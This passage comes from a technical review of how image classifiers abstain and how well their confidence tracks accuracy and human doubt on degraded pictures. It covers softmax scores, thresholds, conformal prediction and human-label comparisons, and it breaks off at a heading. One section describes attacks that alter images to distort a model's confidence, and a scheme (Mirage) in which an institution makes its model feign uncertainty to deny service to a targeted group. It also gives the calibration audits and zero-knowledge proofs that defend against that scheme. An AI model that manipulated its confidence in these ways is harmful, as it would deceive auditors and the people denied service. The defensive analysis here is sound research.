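Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of another, improved ranking and calibration more than any other training method tested. Temperature scaling also improved the ranking of most networks, although its purpose is calibration. It tended to help networks whose fitted temperature was below 1 and hurt those above 1. Dropout at test time made ranking worse, lowering AUROC for VGG-13 from 0.863 to 0.844.

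All these figures come from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they show which networks abstain well on pictures like their training data. The ranking may change when the pictures are dark or blurred.

### Plain softmax against purpose-built scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores on six datasets, including house numbers, wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides. They also corrupted the two CIFAR datasets with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five intensities. They tested general-purpose scores, such as maximum softmax probability, with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They tested the Mahalanobis score only with the transformer, and used only the convolutional network for three methods that learn a confidence score. The table gives AURC (lower is better) for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The last two rows exclude the network's errors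 on known classes, so they measure only whether the score separated right answers from unknown objects.

| Test pictures | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted pictures | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
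| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.222 |

The scores designed to detect novelty did best only on unknown classes. On ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures and unseen subtypes, the softmax score, either alone or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best across the datasets. On the convolutional network, the three learned scores did not consistently beat it either, even on datasets their designers had used. This fits the reason for predicting error instead of novelty, which is that a model can still be right about unfamiliar pictures. The vision transformer labelled 77% of the corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures correctly.

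Jaeger and colleagues also found that the softmax score performs worse when stored in the usual 32-bit format, which rounds any value within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. An image whose top logit leads the others by 18 then gets the same score as one whose top logit leads by 25, so the two can't be ranked. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, 82% of scores rounded to 1, and switching to 64-bit numbers raised the error-detection AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Some published gains over the softmax score may therefore be due to this rounding.

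Later work has refined these findings more than it has overturned them. Using AUGRC changes the order of the leading scores on most datasets, so the exact order in the 2022 comparison depends on its choice of measure, which most of the researchers behind the comparison have since replaced. Li, Sha and colleagues measured a gain from adding a novelty score in 2026, which agrees with the table. The results on the 523 networks cover designs available by early 2023, so the list of best networks may be out of date. Hekler and colleagues showed in 2025 that the newest networks differ from older ones in calibration, but this doesn't show whether their ranking has changed.

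### A clean threshold on degraded pictures

A fixed threshold can fail when the mix of pictures changes, even if the scores rank answers well within each kind of picture. Suppose a network scores 70% of sharp pictures above 0.90 and is right on 95% of those. Under blur, it scores only 40% above 0.90 and is right on 60% of those. With the threshold at 0.90, blur lowers coverage from 70% to 40% and raises selective risk from 5% to 40%. The system answers less often under blur but gives more wrong answers, 16 per hundred pictures instead of 3.5.

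Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The engineer chooses a maximum risk and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The algorithm finds the threshold that lets the model answer the most pictures while meeting both conditions. Jaeger and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-100, with a maximum risk of 15% and a score from ConfidNet, a small added network that estimates the probability of the true class. On ordinary test pictures, the risk hardly exceeded the limit. On corrupted pictures the guarantee failed, first for thresholds set with a larger δ.

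The network was right on 73% of ordinary pictures and 45% of corrupted ones, averaged over the five intensities. With a risk limit of 15%, it could answer at most 86% of the ordinary pictures (73 divided by 0.85) and 53% of the corrupted ones, even if its score ranked every right answer above every wrong one. A fixed threshold can therefore keep the risk on corrupted pictures within the limit only if the scores fall far enough to bring coverage down to 53% or less. Because real scores rank imperfectly, coverage would have to be lower still.

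Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split ImageNet's validation photographs into two halves and set each score's threshold so that 95% of the first half passed. They then measured error on other pictures with the thresholds fixed, counting a refusal as an error because every picture showed a known class. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Test pictures | Maximum logit | ASH | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
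|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half used to set the threshold | 25.1 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Other half | 25.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 34.1 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs | 38.7 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted | 67.7 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 77.1 |

The first three scores carried over well to the other half of the same photographs, but their error rose to about 70% on ImageNet-C. That figure combines refusals with wrong answers, so it does not show how much of the rise came from lost coverage and how much from added risk. Some of the refusals were probably wise. The Mahalanobis score failed even on undegraded photographs, where its error rose by nine points from one half to the other, probably because it fitted the first half too closely. This is a reason not to test a threshold on the pictures used to set it.

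An engineer could instead fix the refusal rate, for example by refusing the least confident 20% of each day's pictures. This gives the people who handle refusals a steady workload. But on a foggy day, when the network is wrong on half the pictures, the system would still answer 80% of them and get at least three in eight of those wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of classes and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled calibration pictures and wants lists that contain the right class 90% of the time. The engineer records the probability the classifier gave to the true class of each picture and sorts the 99 values from highest to lowest. If the 90th value is 0.30, the list for any new picture consists of all classes with a probability of at least 0.30.

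The new picture also has a value, the probability the classifier gives to its true class. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the others. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the top 90, and whenever it does, the list contains the true class. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated, though a poor classifier produces longer lists.

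A system can use the lists to decide when to abstain, answering only if a list contains exactly one class. A picture with 0.48 for camel and 0.42 for giraffe would get a list of two classes, so the system would abstain. But the guarantee is an average over all lists, so it doesn't limit the error rate among lists with one class. The nearly black photograph, with 0.45 for gorilla and 0.06 for every other class, gets the list "gorilla", and the system answers wrongly. The guarantee also doesn't cover the truck, because no list of mammals can contain the right answer.

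Degraded pictures break the assumption that new pictures come from the same source. In the *Predicted Class Correction* test under the heaviest loss of contrast, 76% of the lists were empty and 5% held the right class, so only about a fifth of the non-empty lists were right. The empty lists are reasonable refusals, so the method did less badly at abstaining than the 5% suggests, but its guarantee was still useless for the pictures it did answer.

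### Combining a hard image with an unknown class

Chow's rule and conformal prediction both start from probabilities over known classes, so neither handles the truck. For such pictures, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz use their extra "unknown" logit instead of a separate novelty filter.

This method needs only pictures from known classes. It ranks labelled validation pictures by a novelty score, such as the maximum logit or the distance to the nearest neighbours, and relabels the 5% most unusual as "unknown". It then fits a curve that turns any novelty score into a logit for "unknown", by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the relabelled set. The system abstains on a new picture if "unknown" gets the highest probability.

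For example, suppose the blurred zebra, with a logit of 5 for zebra, gets an "unknown" logit of 3. Its probability of being a zebra becomes 0.81. The truck also has a top logit of 5, but its greater novelty gives it an "unknown" logit of 6, so the softmax gives "rhinoceros" 0.26 and "unknown" 0.72. A clear zebra in a strange setting might have an "unknown" logit of 5, high enough for a novelty filter to reject it. But its zebra logit is 8, so the system answers "zebra" with a confidence of 0.95. Because the probabilities now allow for unknown classes, an engineer can also apply Chow's rule to them.

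However, the combined softmax also accepts an unusual picture of an unknown class if it produces a very large logit for some known class. A plain novelty filter would have rejected that picture. Whether the combination helps depends on which kind of picture is more common. The table compares error rates in percent for a novelty filter and the combined softmax. For the unknown-class pictures, the error rate is the share that the system labelled as a known class.

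| Test pictures | Maximum logit, filter | Maximum logit, combined | Nearest neighbours, filter | Nearest neighbours, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 67.7 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Unknown classes, near (NINCO) | 77.2 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Unknown classes, far (iNaturalist) | 51.8 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 51.1 |

The combination caught more unknown-class pictures in every case, by two to seven points, with almost no loss on clean pictures. It still missed most unknown-class pictures that were similar to ImageNet's. On corrupted pictures, the combination did slightly worse than the filter. The curve is fitted using only the least typical clean photographs as a guide to what counts as "unknown", so there is little reason to expect it to suit a photograph covered in noise.

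### Altered images that change only the confidence

Attacks on classifiers usually aim to change the label, but Galil and El-Yaniv showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) that an attacker can alter images to change a network's confidence without changing its labels. For a system that abstains, this can do as much damage as a wrong label.

If an attacker who knew the right answers lowered the scores of the seven correctly labelled mammal pictures to 0.60 and raised the scores of the three errors to 0.95, accuracy would stay at 70%, so an operator who checked only accuracy would see no change. But the error-detection AUROC would fall from 0.76 to zero, and at a threshold of 0.70 the system would answer only the three pictures it had mislabelled. Comparing confidence with accuracy on a sample of the pictures the system actually received would reveal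 the attack, but someone would have to label that sample. A clean test set would not reveal it, because the attacker would not have altered those pictures.

### Institutions that feign uncertainty

The owner of a system can also manipulate its confidence. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser and colleagues (2025) consider an institution that wants to deny some people a service without appearing to discriminate. It can make its model abstain on them and blame the refusal on uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which contains a chapter on this work, describes an attack called Mirage that lowers a model's confidence on chosen kinds of input, so that the model looks merely cautious to an outsider.

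The defence against feigned uncertainty relies on its being miscalibrated. An auditor runs the model on a reference set with known answers and looks for cases where it is right much more often than its confidence implies. Suppose a reference set of 1,000 cases includes 50 from the targeted group, and the model is right on 48 of them but gives each a confidence of 0.60. Another 20 cases also get 0.60 because the model is actually uncertain about them, and it is right on 12. The answers at 0.60 have a combined accuracy of 86%, a gap of 26 points. This gap adds only about 0.018 to the expected calibration error over the whole set, so an auditor who looked only at the total could miss it.

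A dishonest institution could respond by showing the auditor different scores from the ones it uses. *Confidential Guardian* therefore adds zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The institution proves that each reported score came from the model it deploys, while keeping the model secret. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports that experiments confirmed the two checks together prevent this misuse.

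The calibration check can't detect underconfidence about the targeted group if the reference set contains nobody from that group, so the institution should not choose the set. Underconfidence also doesn't prove bad intent, since Hekler and colleagues found it in ordinary networks such as ConvNeXt. An auditor would have more reason for suspicion if a model were underconfident about one group and well calibrated on everyone else.

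## Whether model confidence follows human judgement on degraded images

A classifier's confidence can match its accuracy overall and still be high on images that people find hard to make out. Whether this is a fault depends on how much people can see in those images and whether their uncertainty reliably predicts their mistakes.

### How recognition falls as pictures get worse

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance Under Visual Distortions*, tested people and neural networks on photographs with increasing amounts of noise or blur. The networks matched or outperformed people on good photographs but did much worse than people on distorted ones. The networks' errors also correlated little with people's errors.

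*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation. People held up better than three well-known networks under nearly all of them, and their errors differed more from the networks' as the signal weakened. Networks trained on one kind of degradation beat people on that kind but failed on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount.

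These comparisons have a problem of scale, because a blur setting and a noise setting have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, replaced the settings with a measure of how far human accuracy falls. They used an existing set of human responses to 65 combinations of distortion type and severity, with four people per combination and 16 categories to choose from. Their score is

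Δ = (L_degraded − L_original) / s_original

L is people's average log odds of a right answer, where an accuracy of a gives log odds of log[a/(1 − a)], and s is the standard deviation of the log odds on undistorted pictures. A condition's score is its L minus the L for undistorted pictures, divided by s. Suppose people are right on 95% of undistorted pictures and s is 0.5. A blur that lowers their accuracy to 85% then scores −2.4, and noise that lowers it to 60% scores −5.1, so the noise is the harder condition, whatever level it was set to.

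The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, which contains 11 of the 65 combinations, people did no better than guessing. These are the clearest cases for abstention, since the four viewers of each combination could make out almost nothing. Xu and colleagues left them out when comparing models with people, because errors made by guessing have no meaningful pattern to compare.

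Error consistency measures how much more often two viewers are both right or both wrong on the same pictures than expected by chance, given their accuracies. If two people are each right on 80% of pictures, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% by chance. If they agree in this way on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Under mild distortion, people mostly failed on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. Under heavy distortion, their errors varied more from person to person. Models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted pictures, but often less accurate when heavy blur removed the fine detail. Almost every model's errors matched a person's less closely than two people's errors matched each other.

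Convolutional networks matched human errors better than vision transformers did under mild distortion, but worse under heavy distortion. Under heavy blur and heavy noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people approached zero. Models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP and BLIP, matched people most consistently across both levels of distortion. These are all established designs, so the ranking may not hold for the newest systems.

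Xu and colleagues compared errors, not confidence, but their result limits how closely model confidence can match human doubt. A classifier whose confidence exactly tracked its chance of error would have low confidence on the images it tends to misclassify, and these only partly overlap with the images people find hard. Some mismatch between model confidence and human doubt is therefore expected even when the confidence score is accurate.

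### Two ways of recording human doubt

Researchers can show a picture to many people and record the share who chose each label, called the human label distribution, or they can ask each person how sure they are. CIFAR-10H provides label distributions for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, each labelled by about 50 people, according to *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021). Researchers usually summarise a label distribution by its entropy divided by log K, where K is the number of classes. This normalised entropy runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes are split equally among all classes. If 30 of 50 people choose "camel" and 20 choose "giraffe" from ten classes, the normalised entropy is 0.29.

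The split in people's votes can differ from their confidence ratings. Fifty people might divide between "camel" and "giraffe" although each is quite sure, or all choose "zebra" for a dim photograph although each is close to guessing. CIFAR-10H also required people to pick one of the ten classes even if they could make out nothing, whereas *VisAlign* let people decline.

Vote entropy from a handful of people is a noisy measure of doubt, so even an ideal model could not correlate perfectly with it. If 80% of all people would call a picture a bear, six randomly chosen people will all say "bear" about a quarter of the time (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26).

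### Whose confidence signals which errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected human ratings and classifier scores on the same degraded images. To make their data set, ImageNet-16H, they took 1,200 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, such as clock, oven, bear and bicycle, and distorted each one with phase noise at four levels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Phase noise shifts each pattern sideways by a random amount, up to 80 degrees at the lowest level and 125 at the highest. This scatters outlines and shapes but leaves the strength of each pattern unchanged.

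In total, 145 people made 28,997 classifications of the 4,800 pictures, with at least six people judging each picture. They rated their confidence in each classification as low, medium or high. They were more accurate when they were more confident, so their ratings helped predict their errors. Steyvers and colleagues retrained five convolutional networks on noisy images to varying degrees, then ran them on the same pictures.

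They then combined one person's answer with one network's answer and measured how often the pair was right. When the two disagree, combining them requires identifying which one is wrong, so if adding a confidence signal improves accuracy, the signal helps to locate errors. The table gives the pair's accuracy in percent, averaged over the five networks.

| What the combination uses | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
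|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 89.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Answers and human ratings | 90.3 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 68.6 |
| Answers and network scores | 92.5 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| Answers, ratings and scores | 92.7 | 89.9 | 84.1 | 72.2 |

Human ratings and network scores both helped more on noisier pictures. Human ratings added 0.8 points at the lowest noise level and 5 at the highest, while network scores added 3 and 7. The scores helped more partly because a network gives a probability for each of the 16 classes, whereas a person gave one three-step rating for the class they chose. With the scores already in use, human ratings added only 0.2 points at the lowest level but 1.5 at the highest, so on the noisiest pictures people's ratings contained information that the networks' scores did not.

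Steyvers and colleagues also estimated how strongly the underlying confidence of two judges correlated across pictures. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and about 0.4 between a person and a network. The pattern held when they reduced the networks' scores to a few coarse steps like the human ratings, so the difference in scales doesn't explain it.

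On one group of images, all six people had low confidence in their answers and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. On another group, all six people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. If the networks had abstained wherever people had low confidence, they would have lost the correct answers in the first group and kept the errors in the second.

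A reanalysis three years later found the confidence scores less useful. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined judgments from the same people and networks using a simpler method, logistic regression, then repeated the analysis with every confidence value set to the same size. Without differences in confidence, human-network pairs did equally well and pairs of networks did slightly better. The researchers attributed this to the networks' scores, which clustered near the top of the scale and so barely distinguished one answer from another.

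The two findings are compatible if the benefit in the earlier study came mostly from using all 16 probabilities and from the way its statistical model rescaled them, though nobody has tested this directly. The reanalysis is still a reason not to treat a network's raw score like a person's "high" or "low" confidence rating. Ratings from a person who uses all three levels are informative, but when a network gives 0.97 to most answers, its scores are of very little use unless the differences near the top are stretched out.

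### How far model doubt follows human doubt

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, calculated the entropy of the human votes and the entropy of a network's probabilities for each picture, then correlated them. They tried six ways of getting the network's probabilities, including ensembles and two methods that recalibrate or predict error after training. The best correlation was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.005 on CIFAR-N, another relabelled version of CIFAR-10, and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H. The ImageNet-16H result came from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the undistorted photographs.

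Mendes and colleagues found weak but statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, and only the CIFAR-N correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Their conclusion that there is no clear correlation is stronger than these results support. CIFAR-N is also the poorest test of the three. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) describes it as having three labels per picture, and three votes can split in only three ways, so they measure human uncertainty only coarsely.

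The ImageNet-16H figure of 0.35 is the one that applies to degraded pictures. Each picture has only about six votes, so chance variation in the votes lowers the figure. If Mendes and colleagues pooled the noise levels, as their description suggests, the pooling raises it, because more noise makes both people and networks less sure. Part of the 0.35 would then reflect only the amount of noise, and the agreement could be weaker among pictures with equal noise.

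The correlation also varied with who classified the images correctly. For an ordinarily trained network on ImageNet-16H, it was 0.22 on images that both people and the network got right, 0.29 on images that people got wrong, and 0.08 on images that people got right and the network got wrong. The last group matters most for abstention, because a confident network is making a mistake that a person would have caught. However, the group may be small, which would make its correlation unreliable.

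### Eight networks against fifty people

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tests eight networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3), all pretrained on large image collections and then fine-tuned on two tasks. One was CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10H as the test set. The other was FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs of faces. Up to ten people labelled each photograph with one of eight expressions, such as happiness, fear and contempt. The networks trained on a single label per image, which for FER+ was the majority vote.

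They measured a network's uncertainty in two ways, by its maximum softmax probability and by the entropy of its probabilities, and ranked the images by each. They compared these rankings with the ranking by human vote entropy, using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones). The correlations for the eight networks were between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy over all eight networks raised the correlations slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57.

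Singh and Pakrashi also counted each of the eight networks' predictions as a vote and checked whether the networks disagreed on the same pictures as people did. The table shows the share of test pictures in each case.

| Who was unanimous | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and networks | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Networks only | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People only | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Neither | 13.9% | 38.5% |

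On half of the CIFAR-10H pictures, all eight networks gave the same answer while people disagreed with each other. Singh and Pakrashi call this a critical failure, in which people "perceive ambiguity and would request expert review" but the models decide confidently. They warn that no rule based on the models' agreement could find such pictures.

That reading is too strong for CIFAR-10H, because unanimity is far harder to reach among 51 people than among eight networks. A single misclick breaks it. If every picture were perfectly clear and each voter had an independent 2% chance of straying, all 51 people would agree on 36% of the pictures (0.98^51), and eight such voters would agree on 85%. The observed figures were 35.7% for people and 83.5% for the networks, so almost the whole gap could come from the number of votes.

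Some of the disagreement also reflects real doubt. Random slips alone would give an average vote entropy of about 0.04, and Singh and Pakrashi report 0.075. The stray votes also follow a pattern, such as "horse" for deer and "dog" for cats. But on a typical picture with any disagreement, about 50 of 51 people still agreed. One stray vote in 51 gives an entropy of 0.042, and two for the same wrong class give 0.072. Singh and Pakrashi note that most of the pictures with any disagreement fall well below the average of 0.075.

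The networks were also nearly always right about these pictures. A majority of the eight networks misclassified only 8 of the 5,044. Declining to answer them would have avoided those 8 errors but given up 5,036 correct answers.

FER+ provides better evidence. It has at most ten human votes per picture, so the comparison with eight networks is roughly even. One dissenting vote in ten gives an entropy of 0.16, and the average was 0.25, so the typical picture had more than one dissenter. The networks were wrong about 103 (9%) of the 1,195 pictures on which they were unanimous and people were not. People plausibly do see different emotions in the same face, so the networks' unanimity hid disagreement that a user would want to know about.

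Even so, the networks' agreement on FER+ gave some indication of whether people agreed. The networks were unanimous on 81% of the faces that people agreed about and 46% of the faces that people disagreed about. On CIFAR-10H, they were unanimous on 93% and 78% of the images, respectively. This much smaller gap would be expected if many of the human disagreements there were mistakes.

Singh and Pakrashi also tested a confidence threshold. They kept only pictures on which the eight networks' average score was above 0.95, which left 84% of CIFAR-10H and 49% of FER+. Average human vote entropy fell from 0.075 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.25 to 0.16 on FER+, and they conclude that a threshold does little to remove ambiguity. These figures imply that the pictures below the threshold had an average entropy of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10H, three times that of the pictures above it, and about 0.33 on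 FER+, twice as much. The threshold did send the more contested pictures for review, but it kept many moderately contested ones.

They anticipate the objection that human doubt doesn't matter where the networks are right. They reply that in use nobody knows the right answer, so a score that ignores human doubt may mislead where it is most needed. This is a fair point about new kinds of pictures, but a developer can still measure how well a score performs on labelled pictures of the same kind, and on CIFAR-10H its performance was excellent.

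The stronger correlation on FER+ might come from its majority-vote training labels, as Singh and Pakrashi suggest, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to tell. Neither Singh and Pakrashi nor Mendes and colleagues report how well one group of people's uncertainty correlates with another's, so a correlation of 0.35 is hard to judge. Xu and colleagues had such a baseline for errors, because they compared each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. On pictures where most disagreement between people comes from mistakes, the correlation between two groups of people might not be much higher than 0.35.

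The CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and the FER+ faces only 48, so some are hard to make out, but nobody deliberately degraded them or varied their quality. The results are about ambiguous pictures and apply to fog and blur only by analogy.

### When people and networks are wrongly sure together

A network whose confidence resembles a person's may share a human fault. Psychologists have found that people become more confident, but no more accurate, when an image's signal and variability increase together. This happens, for example, when an experimenter raises the contrast of a striped pattern and adds enough noise to cancel the benefit.

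In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024), Shekhar and Rahnev tested a small four-layer network, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for the same effect. The task was to classify striped patterns as tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. They trained 25 copies of each network on 10,000 images and tested them at three levels of pattern strength, adjusting contrast and variability to keep accuracy near 70% at every level. Confidence rose with strength in all three networks and all three versions of the task, and averaged above 0.9 in most cases.

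One explanation of the human effect is that people take a mental shortcut, ignoring the evidence against their choice when they judge how sure to be. The networks don't take this shortcut, because their answer and their confidence come from the same output. Shekhar and Rahnev found a simpler cause in that output. Stronger pictures pushed the evidence for the two answers further apart and also made it more variable.

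The effect works like the enlarged logits in the zebra example. Suppose the evidence averages +1 for clockwise patterns and −1 for counterclockwise ones, with a standard deviation of 2. A network that answers by the sign of the evidence is right 69% of the time. If a stronger picture doubles both the averages and the spread, accuracy stays at 69%, but evidence of 2 becomes 4, and two-class softmax raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98. Temperature scaling did not remove the effect because it divides the evidence by the same number at every strength.

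The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2023) describes related work in which an AI model reproduced people's tendency to be more confident than the evidence justifies. RIKEN suggests that this overconfidence may come from subtle cues in what people observe. If so, both results favour explaining it by the images themselves rather than by human psychology.

These experiments used simple patterns and two-way choices, so the size of the effect on photographs is unknown. Grainy pictures with strong contrast would be a natural place to look for it. People and networks might both be overconfident on such pictures, and correlating their confidence alone would make this shared error look like good agreement.

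### Training on human label distributions

If networks don't reflect human doubt because their training labels leave it out, an obvious remedy is to train on it. Ordinary training gives the right class a target of 1, so the network can always lower its loss by enlarging its logits. If the target is instead the human label distribution, 0.6 for camel and 0.4 for giraffe in the earlier example, the loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.6 and 0.4. An output of 0.99 for camel would raise the loss from 0.67 to 1.85. Training therefore favours a finite gap between the logits on images where people disagreed, but it still favours ever larger gaps where they were unanimous.

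*Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H. According to Mendes and colleagues, it found that networks trained on the human label distributions generalised better to new pictures, but it did not measure the networks' uncertainty. Mendes and colleagues measured that uncertainty after adding a subset of the human labels to training. Its correlation with human uncertainty rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. On CIFAR-N it reached 0.09, which was still insignificant.

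So the training helps but leaves most of the variation in human doubt unexplained. Mendes and colleagues also claim better calibration with no loss of accuracy, but the results they report for human labels are the correlations, and a network can follow human doubt more closely without getting better at predicting its own errors. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* gave the opposite warning, that calibrating to one fixed label ignores real ambiguity. Whether to calibrate to human doubt or to a fixed label depends on what the score is for.

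The number of human judgements needed is a further limit. CIFAR-10H took about half a million for 10,000 small pictures, and covering fifteen corruptions at five severities in the same way would take 75 times as many. Labels collected only on clear pictures would teach the network which animals people confuse, such as deer and horses, but not how quickly people stop recognising a deer as fog thickens.

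### Whether people are the right standard

People's confidence needs checking as much as a model's does. Don Moore's research group, which studies overconfidence, compared the two in an undated blog post, *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*. They asked 100 online workers to photograph objects in and around their homes, so that the pictures could not have been in any system's training data, and kept 1,208 of them. Four systems (Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition, Google Vision and Facebook's Detectron2) and a group of people then labelled the objects and gave a confidence for each label. The systems are older than today's vision-language models.

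| Labels compared | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, all labels | 46% | 44% |
| People, all labels | 75% | 66% |
| Systems, confidence of 80% or more | 90% | 63% |
| People, confidence of 80% or more | 94% | 70% |

Among labels given at least 80% confidence, the systems were overconfident by 27 points and people by 24. This comparison is fairer than one over all labels, where people look much more overconfident, because the systems listed many doubtful labels while people named only what they thought most likely. People and systems also gave different kinds of label. For one picture, people gave "remote" and "buttons", and Google Vision gave "indoor" and "font".

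The study measured accuracy by having a separate group of people estimate how many others would report each label in the picture, and the researchers paid them according to these estimates. This builds a human bias into the measure, because a correct label that few people would think of would count as partly wrong, which may lower the systems' accuracy. The study also used ordinary photographs, so it can't show whether people's overconfidence grows or shrinks as pictures get worse.

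Overconfidence of this sort also occurs in tasks other than labelling photographs. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a comparison at Carnegie Mellon University in which both people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at several tasks, including a picture-guessing game.

People can also recognise less than a model does. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* compares single human labels in CIFAR-N, which were right 82% to 83% of the time, with networks trained by thirteen methods designed to cope with label errors. All the networks beat the people, but the labels came from online workers in a hurry, so the comparison doesn't show much about what a careful viewer could do. The ImageNet-16H result is stronger evidence. People beat the networks at the lowest noise level, but at the highest level most of the networks,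 after retraining on noisy pictures, beat the people.

At that level, a network that answers where people cannot may be using detail that survives the noise but that human vision doesn't pick up. Its answer would look like reckless guessing to a person viewing the same picture. Measuring the network's accuracy on many such pictures whose undamaged versions are known can show whether it is guessing. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence, its confidence is sound, even if people can't recognize the pictures. This doesn't justify confidence from a network that has never been trained on the kind of damage in question. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks lost their advantage over people when the kind of noise changed.

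Human agreement doesn't prove that a picture is readable either. Xu and colleagues found that, under mild distortion, people often gave the same wrong answer, which they call a "false lead". If nearly everyone mistakes a blurred photograph of a bear for a dog, vote entropy will be close to zero, and a network trained to match the votes would learn to label the bear a dog with high confidence.

The case for judging model confidence against human judgement is strongest when a person is affected by the model's decision or has to check it. A doctor or driver can more easily accept a model's refusal to answer when the image also looks unreadable to them, and more easily question a confident answer when they see no reason for it. How people respond to the confidence a model displays is a separate question, and the answer depends on the setting.

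When a person takes over the pictures a model declines, though, matching human doubt is the wrong aim. A model that declined exactly the pictures people find unreadable would pass on the ones they are least able to help with. The most useful refusals are on pictures that are hard for the model but easy for people, such as those in ImageNet-16H that all six viewers recognised but at most one network did. Steyvers and colleagues similarly conclude that advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of the person's own judgement.

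The choice of standard therefore depends partly on how the correct label is determined. If a photograph of a clock is noisy, the original photograph settles the label, so confidence should match how often the model is right. For the expression on a face, no such original exists, and the best evidence is how people's judgements divide.

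## Vision-language models asked about images they cannot see

A vision-language model answers in text, so it can abstain in a way that an ordinary classifier cannot. When asked about the nearly black photograph of a zebra, it can write "I can't tell". Whether it does depends heavily on the question, and it often names an animal instead.

### Three signals of doubt

These models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in most of the tests below it writes the most likely one. Researchers look for signs of uncertainty in three places.

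Stated confidence is the number the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is, such as "Confidence: 90". The model generates those digits the way it generates any other text, so they need not match the probabilities it assigned to its answer.

Token-probability confidence uses those probabilities directly. Suppose the question about the dark photograph offers A (horse), B (zebra), C (cow) and D (bus), and the model gives these letters probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, with the other 0.25 spread over tokens that aren't options. Dividing 0.45 by the options' total of 0.75 gives a confidence of 0.60 in "horse". When the model answers in its own words, researchers may average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which can overstate confidence in long answers. If the first of four tokens in a dish's name has a probability of 0.50 and the other three, which are easy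 to predict from the first, each have 0.99, the average is 0.87. This method also requires access to the probabilities, which *Know What You do Not Know* could not get for the three proprietary models it tested.

A prompt can also include refusal as an answer choice, such as "E. I cannot tell". The model then divides probability between refusal and the named objects, which lets it express "none of these" without retraining. The softmax over ten mammals could not express that. Researchers usually record only whether the model chose the option, so an engineer has no threshold to adjust and has to reword the option to change how often the model refuses.

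### Fog measured in metres

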